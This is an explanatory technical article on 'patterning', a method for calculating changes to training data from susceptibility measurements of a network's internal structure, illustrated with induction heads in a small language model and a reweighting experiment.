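# Shaping which mechanisms a neural network learns through its training data and schedule

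## Mechanisms, training data and how structure is measured

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a collection of examples. A mechanism, here, is the computation inside a network that produces a behaviour. Quite different mechanisms can reach the same low error on the same examples, so two networks may look identical in training but behave differently on kinds of input that training did not contain. Researchers have tried to influence which mechanisms a network learns by changing which examples it sees, in what order, at what stage of training, and how much each example counts. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) proposed calculating the change to the data from measurements of the network's internal structure.

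### One task, two rules

A small copying task shows how the ambiguity arises. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of tokens, the units into which a language model divides text. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the network has to output the token that followed the first. For example, in the sequence b k d T m c f a T, where T is the trigger, the answer is m.

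In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the pair T m and the second trigger (three and three in this case). Two rules therefore get every training sequence right. A network can find the earlier T and copy the token after it, or it can ignore the content and calculate the answer's position from that of the second trigger. For example, if the second trigger is at position 9, the answer is at position (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

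If the first trigger comes earlier, as in b T m k d c f a T, the content rule still gives m, but the positional rule gives d, the filler token now at position 5.

Testing a network on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data does not show which rule it learned, because those examples have the same regularity. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons that a network could sort by shape, number of white pixels or location. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once location no longer matched the category. Only out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on a kind of input absent from the training data, can distinguish such rules. The training data also do not determine which rule is the right one. People want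 the shape rule because of knowledge about stars and moons that is not in the training set.

### What can change in the data

Reweighting multiplies the loss (the error measure that training lowers) on chosen examples. An example with a multiplier of 2 has twice its usual effect on a training step, and one with a multiplier of 0 has none. Changing the mixture alters the share of each kind of example by adding, removing or generating some. These two methods overlap a good deal, because showing an example twice as often has, on average, about the same effect as doubling its loss. Changing the order rearranges the same examples, and a deliberate order is called a curriculum. Timing is when an intervention applies, for instance only during the first part of training, with ordinary data afterwards.

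Changes to the training data or schedule act before or while the mechanism forms. The more familiar alternative is to train the network first, find the component responsible for a behaviour, and then alter its weights or activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three difficulties with this approach in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. An analysis may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. The work scales poorly to large models and long outputs. Even when experiments have confirmed a mechanism, editing it may not reliably control the behaviour, since an edit that works in one model or setting may fail in another. Changing the data avoids the need to edit a finished mechanism, but one example can affect many things that the network is learning at the time.

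### Transformers and induction heads

Most of the networks in the cases are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the standard design a layer has two parts:

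$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can read, turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values to the current position in those proportions. A head "attends" to a position when that position gets a large proportion. Researchers call a mechanism a circuit when they can locate it in particular heads or MLPs and the connections between them.

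For a model that predicts tokens, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same data but may end with different weights.

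An induction head carries out the content rule of the copying task. Given a text that contains A B and later A again, it raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, describes how this takes two heads in successive layers. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of B also records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head in the later layer matches the current token to that record, attends to B and copies it into the prediction. A single ordinary layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A at first have no information in common. Kawata and colleagues used one layer for their proofs, so they built the identity of the previous token into each input vector.

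*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests for induction heads using a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens have no grammar or topic that could guide attention, so attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence is good evidence of induction. A head's induction score is the average of this attention.

Induction heads matter beyond literal repetition because they are linked to in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt to solve a task. (In-weights learning uses information that training has stored in the weights.) Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text, because a model that uses its context should predict the later token better. In models with one to three layers and no MLPs, this measure improved at about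 the time induction heads formed, and removing the heads made it worse. This is fairly direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, but these experiments don't establish the wider claim that they play a major part in large models too.

### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

Finding a known circuit requires knowing what to look for. Patterning uses a more general measurement from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

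SGD produces one setting of the weights. The posterior is a probability distribution over all possible settings, given the data. It begins with a prior, φ(w), which says how probable each setting w is before any data come in, and then favours the settings that predict the data well. For n examples on which w has average loss L(w),

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}$$

A solution in this picture is a region of weight space around a low point of the loss. How much probability the region holds depends on how low the loss gets there, and also on how much room there is, that is, how many nearby settings do almost equally well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by looking at all the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks,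 so does their volume, and in the simplest case it shrinks as a power of ε:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. When the tolerance is small, λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved.

With two weights, the loss w₁² + w₂² is a bowl with λ = 1, so a tolerance 16 times smaller leaves a sixteenth of the volume. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4, and the same reduction leaves half the volume. This second loss has long flat valleys, because either weight can vary freely as long as the other is zero. Murfet explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that where the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. With ten weights, the LLC is 5 if there are ten squares and 4 if there are eight, since two weights then have no effect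 on the loss. A low LLC therefore means that many changes to the weights don't affect the loss, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

To compare solutions, one adds up the unnormalised posterior over each region and takes minus the logarithm of the sum. The result is the region's free energy, and a lower free energy means more probability. Watanabe's theory gives an approximation for large n:

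$$F \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Here w* is the solution at the centre of the region. The formula trades off accuracy against simplicity. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the LLC term grows only with log n, so a difference in loss that persists as n grows eventually outweighs a difference in LLC. When two solutions have equal loss, the loss terms cancel and the posterior puts more weight on the solution with the lower LLC.

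Suppose two solutions have the same loss and LLCs of 10 and 12, and n is 100,000. Their free energies differ by 2 × log 100,000, or about 23.03, so the posterior odds favor the simpler solution by e²³·⁰³, or about 10 billion, to 1. This ignores lower-order terms, which can shift the odds by a factor of ten or more. The preference would disappear if the more complex solution's loss were lower by just 0.00023 per example.

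The LLC is useful for steering because it depends on the data. Changing the distribution of examples changes the LLC of each solution, perhaps by different amounts, even if every solution still fits perfectly. Wang and Murfet used this to choose between two rules for classifying parentheses.

The odds of 10 billion to 1 are calculated under the posterior, but networks are trained with SGD, not by sampling from the posterior. The argument therefore depends on SGD ending up, more often than not, in regions where the posterior probability is high. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and Murfet said in the interview that he did not expect the relation between SGD and the posterior to be settled soon. The odds should not be taken as a forecast of how many training runs will find each solution.

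The LLC is hard to measure because no one can map the volume around a solution in millions of dimensions. Researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights and takes gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by n/log n. Lau and colleagues checked this method on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications whose true LLC is known from theory, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained an image classifier with different learning rates and batch sizes. Most of the training losses fell to zero, but the LLC estimates differed and were lower where test accuracy was higher.

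Language models have no known true value to check estimates against. Murfet thought the absolute numbers for these models were most likely wrong and trusted the changes more. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that theory does not guarantee that the sampler converges. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull towards the trained weights ad hoc and objects that the method needs many passes through the data. Comparisons between similar networks measured with the same settings are more reliable than any single figure.

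### Two expectations

One view of all this is that the data decide which mechanism forms. The copying task supports it. Each filler length teaches the network a separate positional link (from position 9 to 5, from 11 to 6 and so on), whereas every length teaches the same content rule. Mixing lengths therefore dilutes the positional rule and leaves the other intact. Kawata and colleagues put a number on the dilution, the max-sum ratio:

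$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. With one length R is 1; with lengths 3 to 8 in equal shares it is about 0.27. They proved that below a threshold the network learns the content rule and generalises, and that above a threshold of the same order it fails on some new sequences. The more trigger tokens there are, the lower R has to be. The proof covers a one-layer network after a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. In a three-layer transformer with ordinary training the same shift appeared, less sharply.

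The opposing expectation is that changing the data makes little difference, because networks may arrive at much the same mechanisms anyway. Barez and colleagues report attention patterns and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales, which supports the claim that networks converge on the same kind of algorithm. They find less support for the stronger claim that internal representations also converge, and recent studies have found the usual similarity measures fragile.

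Chance may also largely determine which mechanism a network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that the seed, along with the network's depth and a training setting, influenced which parenthesis rule a network learned from the same data. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), a study of how generative models learn rules, two of three runs on one difficult setting learned the rule after about 100,000 steps, while the third never learned it and began to memorise instead. On an easier setting the runs agreed closely. If chance plays that large a part near the edge of what a network can learn, a single run on altered data is very weak evidence of the change's effect, and researchers need to compare how often each mechanism forms across many seeds, with and without the change.

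## From a wanted structure to training data: the inverse problem

Most research on the internals of neural networks starts from a trained network and tries to identify its mechanisms. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed working in the opposite direction, which they call patterning. A researcher chooses a change in internal structure, such as a stronger induction circuit, and then calculates a change to the training data that should produce it. *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer by Elliott and Murfet (May 2026), derives the theory from its origins in physics. All three work at the research organisation Timaeus, so the proposal and its fullest exposition come from the same group.

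### Measuring the response to a change in the data

Wang and Murfet quantify a network's structure with observables, which are functions f(w) of the weights. The average of an observable over the posterior, written ⟨f⟩, serves as one coordinate of the structure. For an attention head, f(w) is the rise in loss when the head's weights change and all other weights stay at their trained values. A small average rise means that many changes to the head raise the loss only slightly. If all the network's weights may change, the same average multiplied by a constant is the usual estimate of the LLC.

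The posterior here differs a little from the one in the previous section:

$$p(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-n\beta L(w)}$$

L(w) is now the average loss over the whole data distribution q, not over n fixed examples, so the posterior changes smoothly with q. The researcher chooses the factor β, and a value below 1 spreads the probability more widely around the good solutions.

Let q′ be some other distribution, for instance one that contains only computer code. Replacing a fraction h of the training data with data from q′ changes the average loss to

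$$L_h(w) = (1-h)\,L(w) + h\,L'(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L = L' - L$$

where L′ is the average loss on q′. The posterior shifts, and the average of f shifts with it. The susceptibility is the rate of that shift at the start, divided by nβ:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle f\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

Measuring this directly would take a second posterior for the altered data. A short calculation makes that unnecessary. First write the average as a ratio:

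$$\langle f\rangle_h = \frac{N(h)}{Z(h)}, \qquad N(h)=\int f\, e^{-n\beta L_h}\varphi\, dw, \qquad Z(h)=\int e^{-n\beta L_h}\varphi\, dw$$

Only the exponential depends on h, and differentiating it brings down a factor of −nβΔL. At h = 0, therefore, N′/Z = −nβ⟨fΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle f\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = \frac{N'}{Z} - \frac{N}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z'}{Z} = -n\beta\big(\langle f\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle f\rangle\langle \Delta L\rangle\big)$$

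The bracket is the covariance of f and ΔL under the original posterior. Dividing by nβ leaves

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta L)$$

Two quantities have a positive covariance when they tend to be high together. The minus sign appears because data favour weights with a low loss. If weights with a high f mostly predict the new data well, then ΔL is low where f is high, so the covariance is negative and adding the new data raises ⟨f⟩.

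For example, suppose the posterior has only two possible settings of the weights, A and B, each with probability 1/2. Let f be 1 at A and 0 at B, so that ⟨f⟩ is the probability of A, and let ΔL be −0.1 at A and +0.1 at B. The average of f × ΔL is −0.05 and the average of ΔL is zero, so the covariance is −0.05 and χ is 0.05. With nβ = 10, replacing a tenth of the data should raise the probability of A by 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05, from 0.5 to 0.55. The exact value is 0.5498.

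Physicists call the identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem and use it to infer how a material would respond to a push from how its parts fluctuate together without one. Elliott and Murfet demonstrate this on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall with a single gap down the middle of a 20-by-20 grid and computed how closely one magnet on the left varied with the total of each half (their covariance). At moderate temperatures, the magnet's covariance with its own half reached at least 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the covariances alone revealed the wall. Near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align, the ratio dropped towards 1 and the covariances no longer revealed the wall. In a neural network, training examples replace the single magnet, and attention heads or other components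 replace the two halves.

### The matrix and its inverse

The other distribution q′ can also be a single training example z. If ℓ_z(w) is the loss on that example, its susceptibility is

$$\chi_z(f) = -\mathrm{Cov}(f,\; \ell_z - L)$$

Subtracting L makes these values average to zero over the training data, as they should, because giving every example the same extra weight doesn't change the distribution. The susceptibility to any other distribution is the average of χ_z over that distribution, so one set of measurements covers every small shift in the data.

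The measurements form a matrix X with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. The entry in row j and column k is the susceptibility of observable j to example k. Let dq be a list of small changes in the examples' shares of the data, and dμ the list of resulting changes in the posterior averages. Then

$$d\mu = n\beta\, X\, dq$$

Patterning starts from a wanted change dμ* and solves for dq. An ordinary matrix inverse won't do, because X is rarely square. Often many different data changes have the same effect, and sometimes no data change has exactly the effect wanted. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written X†, copes with both situations:

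$$dq_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\, X^{\dagger}\, d\mu^{*}$$

If several data changes reach the target, the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If none does, it gives the smallest of those that come closest. Wang and Murfet call this formula, without the constant nβ, the fundamental equation of patterning. A smaller change is preferable in practice because X describes the response to slight changes in the data, so the measurement is more reliable for smaller interventions.

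The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent parts, makes it easier to see what the formula does:

$$X = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}, \qquad dq_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\sum_{\alpha:\,\sigma_\alpha>0} \frac{u_\alpha\cdot d\mu^{*}}{\sigma_\alpha}\, v_\alpha$$

Each v is a pattern of weight increases and decreases across the training examples. Each u is a combination of observables, and σ measures how strongly the two are coupled. Changing the data along one v moves the structure only along its partner u. The formula splits the target into the directions u and, for each, applies the partner v in an amount inversely proportional to σ. A weakly coupled direction therefore needs a large change in the data. Any part of the target outside the coupled directions drops out of the sum, because no reweighting of these examples can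 produce it.

In the simplest case, the target is a single u, and the solution is a multiple of its partner v. Wang and Murfet's experiment with induction heads uses this case.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data consist of three equal groups, A, B and C, and that there are two observables. To keep the numbers simple, leave out nβ and let each entry of the solution be the change in a group's multiplier, which starts at 1. The matrix is

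$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Extra weight on A raises both observables. Extra weight on B lowers the first and raises the second, and extra weight on C lowers only the second. Each row sums to zero, for the reason given above.

The target (1, 0) means raising the first observable by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. The two rows are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 0, so the solution is a multiple of the first row. That row's squared length is 2, and dividing the row by 2 gives (0.5, −0.5, 0). Examples in A now count 1.5 times as much as before, those in B count half as much, and those in C count the same. The first observable changes by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

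If the first observable were ten times less responsive, its row would be (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the same target would require (5, −5, 0). Group A would get a multiplier of 6 and group B a multiplier of −4, and the negative multiplier would train the network to do worse on B. The arithmetic is still correct, but the theory only covers changes much smaller than this.

A third observable can make a target unreachable. If we add a third row, (2, 0, −2), which is the sum of the original two, then the third observable always changes by the sum of the changes in the other two, however the data change. The target (1, 0, 0) is therefore impossible. The pseudo-inverse still returns a solution, roughly (0.28, −0.39, 0.11), which raises the first observable by two thirds, lowers the second by a third and raises the third by a third. Anyone who uses the method should multiply the solution by X to see how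 much of the target it would achieve.

In real training, Elliott and Murfet write the weight of example i as 1 + εs_i. The numbers s_i add up to zero and give the direction of the change, while ε sets its size. They treat ε as a tunable parameter because a large value can make weights negative or invalidate the approximation. In the experiments on induction heads and parentheses, Wang and Murfet took the direction from measurements and chose the size themselves. Those experiments can show whether susceptibilities identify the right data, but not whether the equation predicts how far the structure will move.

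### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

All of this relies on the hypothesis from the previous section that SGD tends to find what the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet support it by citing Mingard and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), and they add that their own interventions had the predicted effects under SGD.

The second reply has some force, but less than it may seem, because most people would expect a network that gets no training signal from repeated text to be slow to learn to repeat text, whatever they think of posteriors. Better evidence would be a case where susceptibilities identified useful data that simpler measures missed.

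Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, come close to such a case. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids in which occupied cells always formed a connected path from bottom to top. Before the selection for connected paths, each cell had a 35% to 60% chance of being occupied, depending on the grid. The network read each grid one cell at a time. Most cells were irrelevant to the path, so they looked at the contribution of critical cells, those that had to be occupied for a path to exist, given the cells the network had already seen.

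This contribution was larger for sparser grids throughout training, which suggested that sparse grids were better for learning about paths. Hitchcock and colleagues then retrained the network on mixtures with a larger share of either sparse or dense grids. Networks trained on extra sparse grids learned to generate connected paths sooner, and those trained on extra dense grids learned to do so later. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as cleanly as the contribution did. Comparing the gradient on grids of a given density with the gradient at critical cells did not either, though it showed a somewhat similar pattern.

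The result, from one synthetic task, supports using susceptibilities to choose data for ordinary training. The method depends heavily on the choice of observable. Without the restriction to critical cells, the susceptibility mainly reflected how well the network fitted the various densities, and it changed sign near the average density of the training mixture. The researchers chose the data by reading the measurements directly, without inverting a matrix.

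The measurement and the intervention also apply to different stages of training. The sampler explores the neighbourhood of one set of trained weights, whereas the retrained network starts from random weights and may settle in another region. For the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet measured a trained network and used the resulting data weights to train new networks from the start. Another experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues suggests why this difference could matter. They trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles and measured how its attention heads responded to extra data with strong collisions. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning that such data would raise the average loss. It turned negative at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. Interventions calculated from the early and later measurements would therefore have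 pointed in opposite directions.

A more general criticism of singular learning theory is that a low LLC gives no reason to expect a solution to generalise in the way people want. The LLC measures simplicity relative to how the network encodes functions, and by that measure a shortcut may well be simpler than the wanted solution. This is a problem if we rely on training to find good solutions by itself. It is less of a problem for patterning, which aims to change the data until the wanted solution has the advantage, although the user still has to know which solution that is.

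### Finite changes

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but real changes to a data set are finite, so the linear estimate has some error. In the two-setting example, the estimate was almost exact when a tenth of the data changed. If all the data change, it gives A a probability of 1, whereas the true value is 0.88. With nβ = 30, the value that Wang and Murfet used for their language model, the estimate for a complete change is 2, which is impossible for a probability, and the true value is 0.998. The estimate has the right direction in each case, but for large changes its size is too inaccurate to use.

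With many observables, even the direction can be wrong, because a finite change in the data also changes the susceptibilities. In the parenthesis task, one altered data set shifted the LLCs differently than Wang and Murfet intended, and they suggest the limits of the linear approximation as a possible reason.

The natural remedy is to make a small change, train for a while, measure again and adjust. Wang and Murfet propose this as the full form of patterning, but their experiments used a single intervention fixed at the start. Repeated measurement would take a lot of compute. Measuring one checkpoint of their language model, which has only 3 million weights, took about 40 million forward passes (runs of the network on one sample), compared with about 15 million for the entire training run. They project that the ratio will improve with size, because the compute needed for compute-optimal training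 grows with the square of the number of weights, while the compute needed to measure a checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of weights. This assumes that the number of components measured stays the same, but larger models have more components to measure.

### Errors in the estimated matrix

The averages in X have to be estimated, using a finite data set in place of the distribution and samples from SGLD, the noisy version of gradient descent described earlier, in place of the posterior. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) addresses the first substitution. It proves that the covariance calculated from n examples converges to the true one as nβ grows without limit and β shrinks to zero, as happens when β = 1/log n, for example. The proof covers models with flat valleys in the loss, where classical methods fail.

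They explicitly leave aside sampling error. According to earlier work they cite, SGLD with a constant step size settles on a distribution that differs from the intended one. The theorem therefore establishes that the estimator targets the right quantity, but not how close a particular run comes to it, especially since the theorem concerns a limit and Wang and Murfet's experiments used nβ values of 30 and 100.

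Hitchcock and colleagues chose their sampler settings using checks that did not involve the susceptibilities, then pointed out that the predictions came true. They also say that they did not systematically study how sensitive the results were to those settings. The correct predictions are good evidence that the measurements are in the right order (sparse grids above dense ones). An inversion also needs accurate magnitudes, because it divides by the measured strengths, so an error in a small strength can greatly distort the result.

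In the worked example, if the true first row is (1, −1, 0) and the estimate is (0.95, −0.95, 0), the solution for group A changes from 0.5 to about 0.53. If the true row is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and an error of the same size turns it into (0.05, −0.05, 0), the solution doubles from 5 to 10. In general, Elliott and Murfet explain, an error of δ in the matrix produces an error of order δ/σ² in the pseudo-inverse. The worst case is a direction whose true strength is zero. The exact formula would leave it out, but noise gives it a small positive strength, and the formula then produces a huge change in the data from noise alone.

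Their remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces each factor 1/σ in the solution with

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+\lambda}$$

for some positive λ that the researcher chooses. (This λ has nothing to do with the LLC.) For a strong coupling the two factors are nearly equal. For a very weak one, 1/σ explodes while the new factor goes to zero, and it can never exceed 1/(2√λ). With λ = 0.1, the original example gives about (0.48, −0.48, 0) and reaches 95% of the target. The weakly coupled version gives (0.83, −0.83, 0) instead of (5, −5, 0), which is a feasible reweighting but reaches only a sixth of the target.

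Elliott and Murfet state that, for any fixed λ, the ridge-regularised pseudo-inverse of the estimated matrix converges to that of the true matrix, which is not guaranteed for the plain pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation makes the inversion safer but doesn't strengthen weak couplings. It also deliberately introduces bias, because the method no longer aims for the full target in weakly coupled directions.

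The standard estimate of an observable for a single component, such as a head, is off by an unknown factor because researchers don't compute how much of the whole posterior belongs to that head's slice of weight space. The factor is the same for every training example, so dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes it exactly. This loses nothing important when the goal is to find which examples a head responds to, but it changes what the target of an inversion means. Strengthening one head and weakening another "equally" now means changing each by the same number of its own standard deviations, and the two changes may be quite different in the original units.

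### Influence functions as an alternative

Patterning resembles an older method. An influence function estimates how a model's output or loss would change if one training example counted for more. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), to trace predictions back to training examples. Suppose that training has reached a minimum w*. Extra weight on example z moves the minimum slightly, and the effect on a quantity f is proportional to

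$$-\nabla f(w^*)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z(w^*)$$

Here ∇ is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient on the right is the push the example gives the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient on the left converts the change in the weights into a change in f.

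Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, this quantity divided by nβ agrees with the susceptibility to leading order. Neural networks seldom have such minima. In the flat valleys of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the previous section, some second derivatives are zero and H has no inverse. The covariance formula still makes sense there because it doesn't require an inverse Hessian.

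*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian influence function, which is minus the covariance between the losses on two examples, multiplied by β. Apart from that constant and the centring, it is a susceptibility whose observable is the loss on a chosen example. *Infusion* (2026) applies influence functions to the inverse problem, using them in reverse to work out edits to training documents.

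The Bayesian influence function and patterning therefore use the same mathematics but differ in their choice of observable. As Wang and Murfet point out, influence functions usually target predictions, such as the loss on a test example, while patterning targets quantities that describe the inside of the network.

Whether the internal target is worth the extra effort depends on what people know in advance. In the copying task, the sequence b T m k d c f a T separates the content rule from the positional rule. Someone who wants the content rule could use the loss on that sequence as the observable and look for training data that lower it, without identifying a circuit. An internal observable is more attractive when nobody knows which inputs would separate the mechanisms, or when the aim is to study a particular component. *Patterning* does not compare the two approaches experimentally on the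 same task. The closest comparison is the gradient comparison by Hitchcock and colleagues, which amounts to an influence function without the inverse Hessian. It partly resembled the susceptibility and was much simpler to compute, but it showed less clearly which data would help.

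## Reweighting data to speed up or prevent induction heads in a small language model

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million weights. The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so many words take several tokens. The original copy trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, court opinions and other text.

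Earlier research had worked out what some of the 16 heads do. In the first layer, two heads attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. In the second layer, two are induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model learned common pairs of tokens first and then longer patterns. The previous-token heads began to form before step 9,000, and the induction heads formed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

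### How one component came to stand for repetition

Measuring the susceptibility of each head to a single token gives 16 numbers, one per head. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a negative value "expression" and a positive value "suppression". A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more probable, so the head was probably lowering its probability.

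They measured 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, rescaled each head's values to the same mean and spread, and applied principal component analysis. Apart from the rescaling, this is the singular value decomposition from the previous section, with components ordered by how much of the variation among tokens they explain. For each component, every head has a loading, which is its share in that component, and every token has a score.

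The first component explained more than 95% of the variance in each layer. All heads contributed to it about equally, and it mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but its loadings were positive for every head in the induction circuit and negative for all the others. Word endings were prominent among the tokens with the most positive scores, and repeated pairs among those with the most negative scores.

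Baker and colleagues define a repeated pair as two tokens that occurred together earlier in the same text, where the second follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. The 5% limit excludes pairs that are common in any text. For instance, in an abstract about the enzyme cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha, Wang and Murfet found strongly negative scores on rare biological terms, but only from each term's second appearance onward.

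The analysis did not use the earlier findings about the heads, but it identified the circuit in all four models that Baker and colleagues examined, each trained with a different seed. This is good evidence that the component is connected to the circuit.

Wang and Murfet caution, however, that the component captures a balance between the circuit and the rest of the model. Once the circuit has formed, it promotes the repeated token while the other heads suppress that token, so a change in the component could come from either. The interpretation also depends on the rescaling. In the raw values, every head has a positive average susceptibility to repeated pairs, so even the induction heads would count as suppressing them, and the circuit would stand out only by the size of its values.

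For the retraining, they used a version of the component computed from both layers together, which separates the heads less cleanly. First-layer heads mostly have positive loadings and second-layer heads negative ones, and the circuit's heads have the most positive loadings within their own layer. Moving the model's structure along this component therefore only roughly corresponds to strengthening the circuit.

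### Training with altered token weights

When the target is a single component, the patterning equation changes each token's weight in proportion to its score. To strengthen the circuit, tokens with negative scores should get more weight. Wang and Murfet turned the scores into multipliers on each token's loss. Tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens scoring above 0 always had a weight of 1, and the weight varied linearly between −2 and 0. For example, a token scoring −1 got a weight of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.5. At weight 0, the repeated words stayed in the network's input, but it got no training signal for predicting them.

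This only partly follows the equation. When the equation raises the weight of repeated pairs, it also lowers the weight of tokens with positive scores, such as word endings, but the researchers left the weights of those tokens unchanged.

They trained four networks with different seeds in each condition, 16 in all. To save compute, they measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated it until about step 20,000. The networks at weight 1 trained on the same repeated text, so the repetition can't explain differences between the conditions. To detect induction heads, they used Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score, which measures the same kind of attention as the induction score described earlier. This score does not depend on the susceptibilities that guided the intervention.

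| Weight of strongly negative tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one seed) | Loss on the original data (one seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0.98% | highest |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% | lowest |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than at weight 1 | 2.88% | in between |
| 4 | earlier and stronger than at weight 1, often three | 2.16% | in between |

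The previous-token heads in the first layer changed in a similar way, so the intervention affected both parts of the circuit. Lowering and raising the weights had opposite effects, whereas one would expect both changes to push the induction heads in the same direction if they acted only by disturbing the training data.

It is unclear whether weight 0 prevents the circuit or only delays it. Wang and Murfet say in their conclusion that suppression prevented it entirely, but elsewhere they write "delaying or preventing". In the original run, the induction heads were still forming until about step 17,500, so training that stops near step 20,000 leaves little time for a late circuit to appear.

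The researchers reported attention scores and susceptibilities, but not the change in the heads' posterior averages, which is what the equation predicts.

The variance explained by the second component comes closer to the original target. At weight 0 it was only a third of its value at weight 1, as one would expect if the network no longer treated repeated pairs differently from other tokens. At weight 4 it was also lower than at weight 1, even though the induction heads were stronger. This drop may be due to chance, since two networks trained without reweighting differ by nearly as much (the original model's share was 2.24%). The researchers also ran a separate principal component analysis on each network, so the second component may not be the same pattern in each. The variance explained can indicate whether a circuit formed, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

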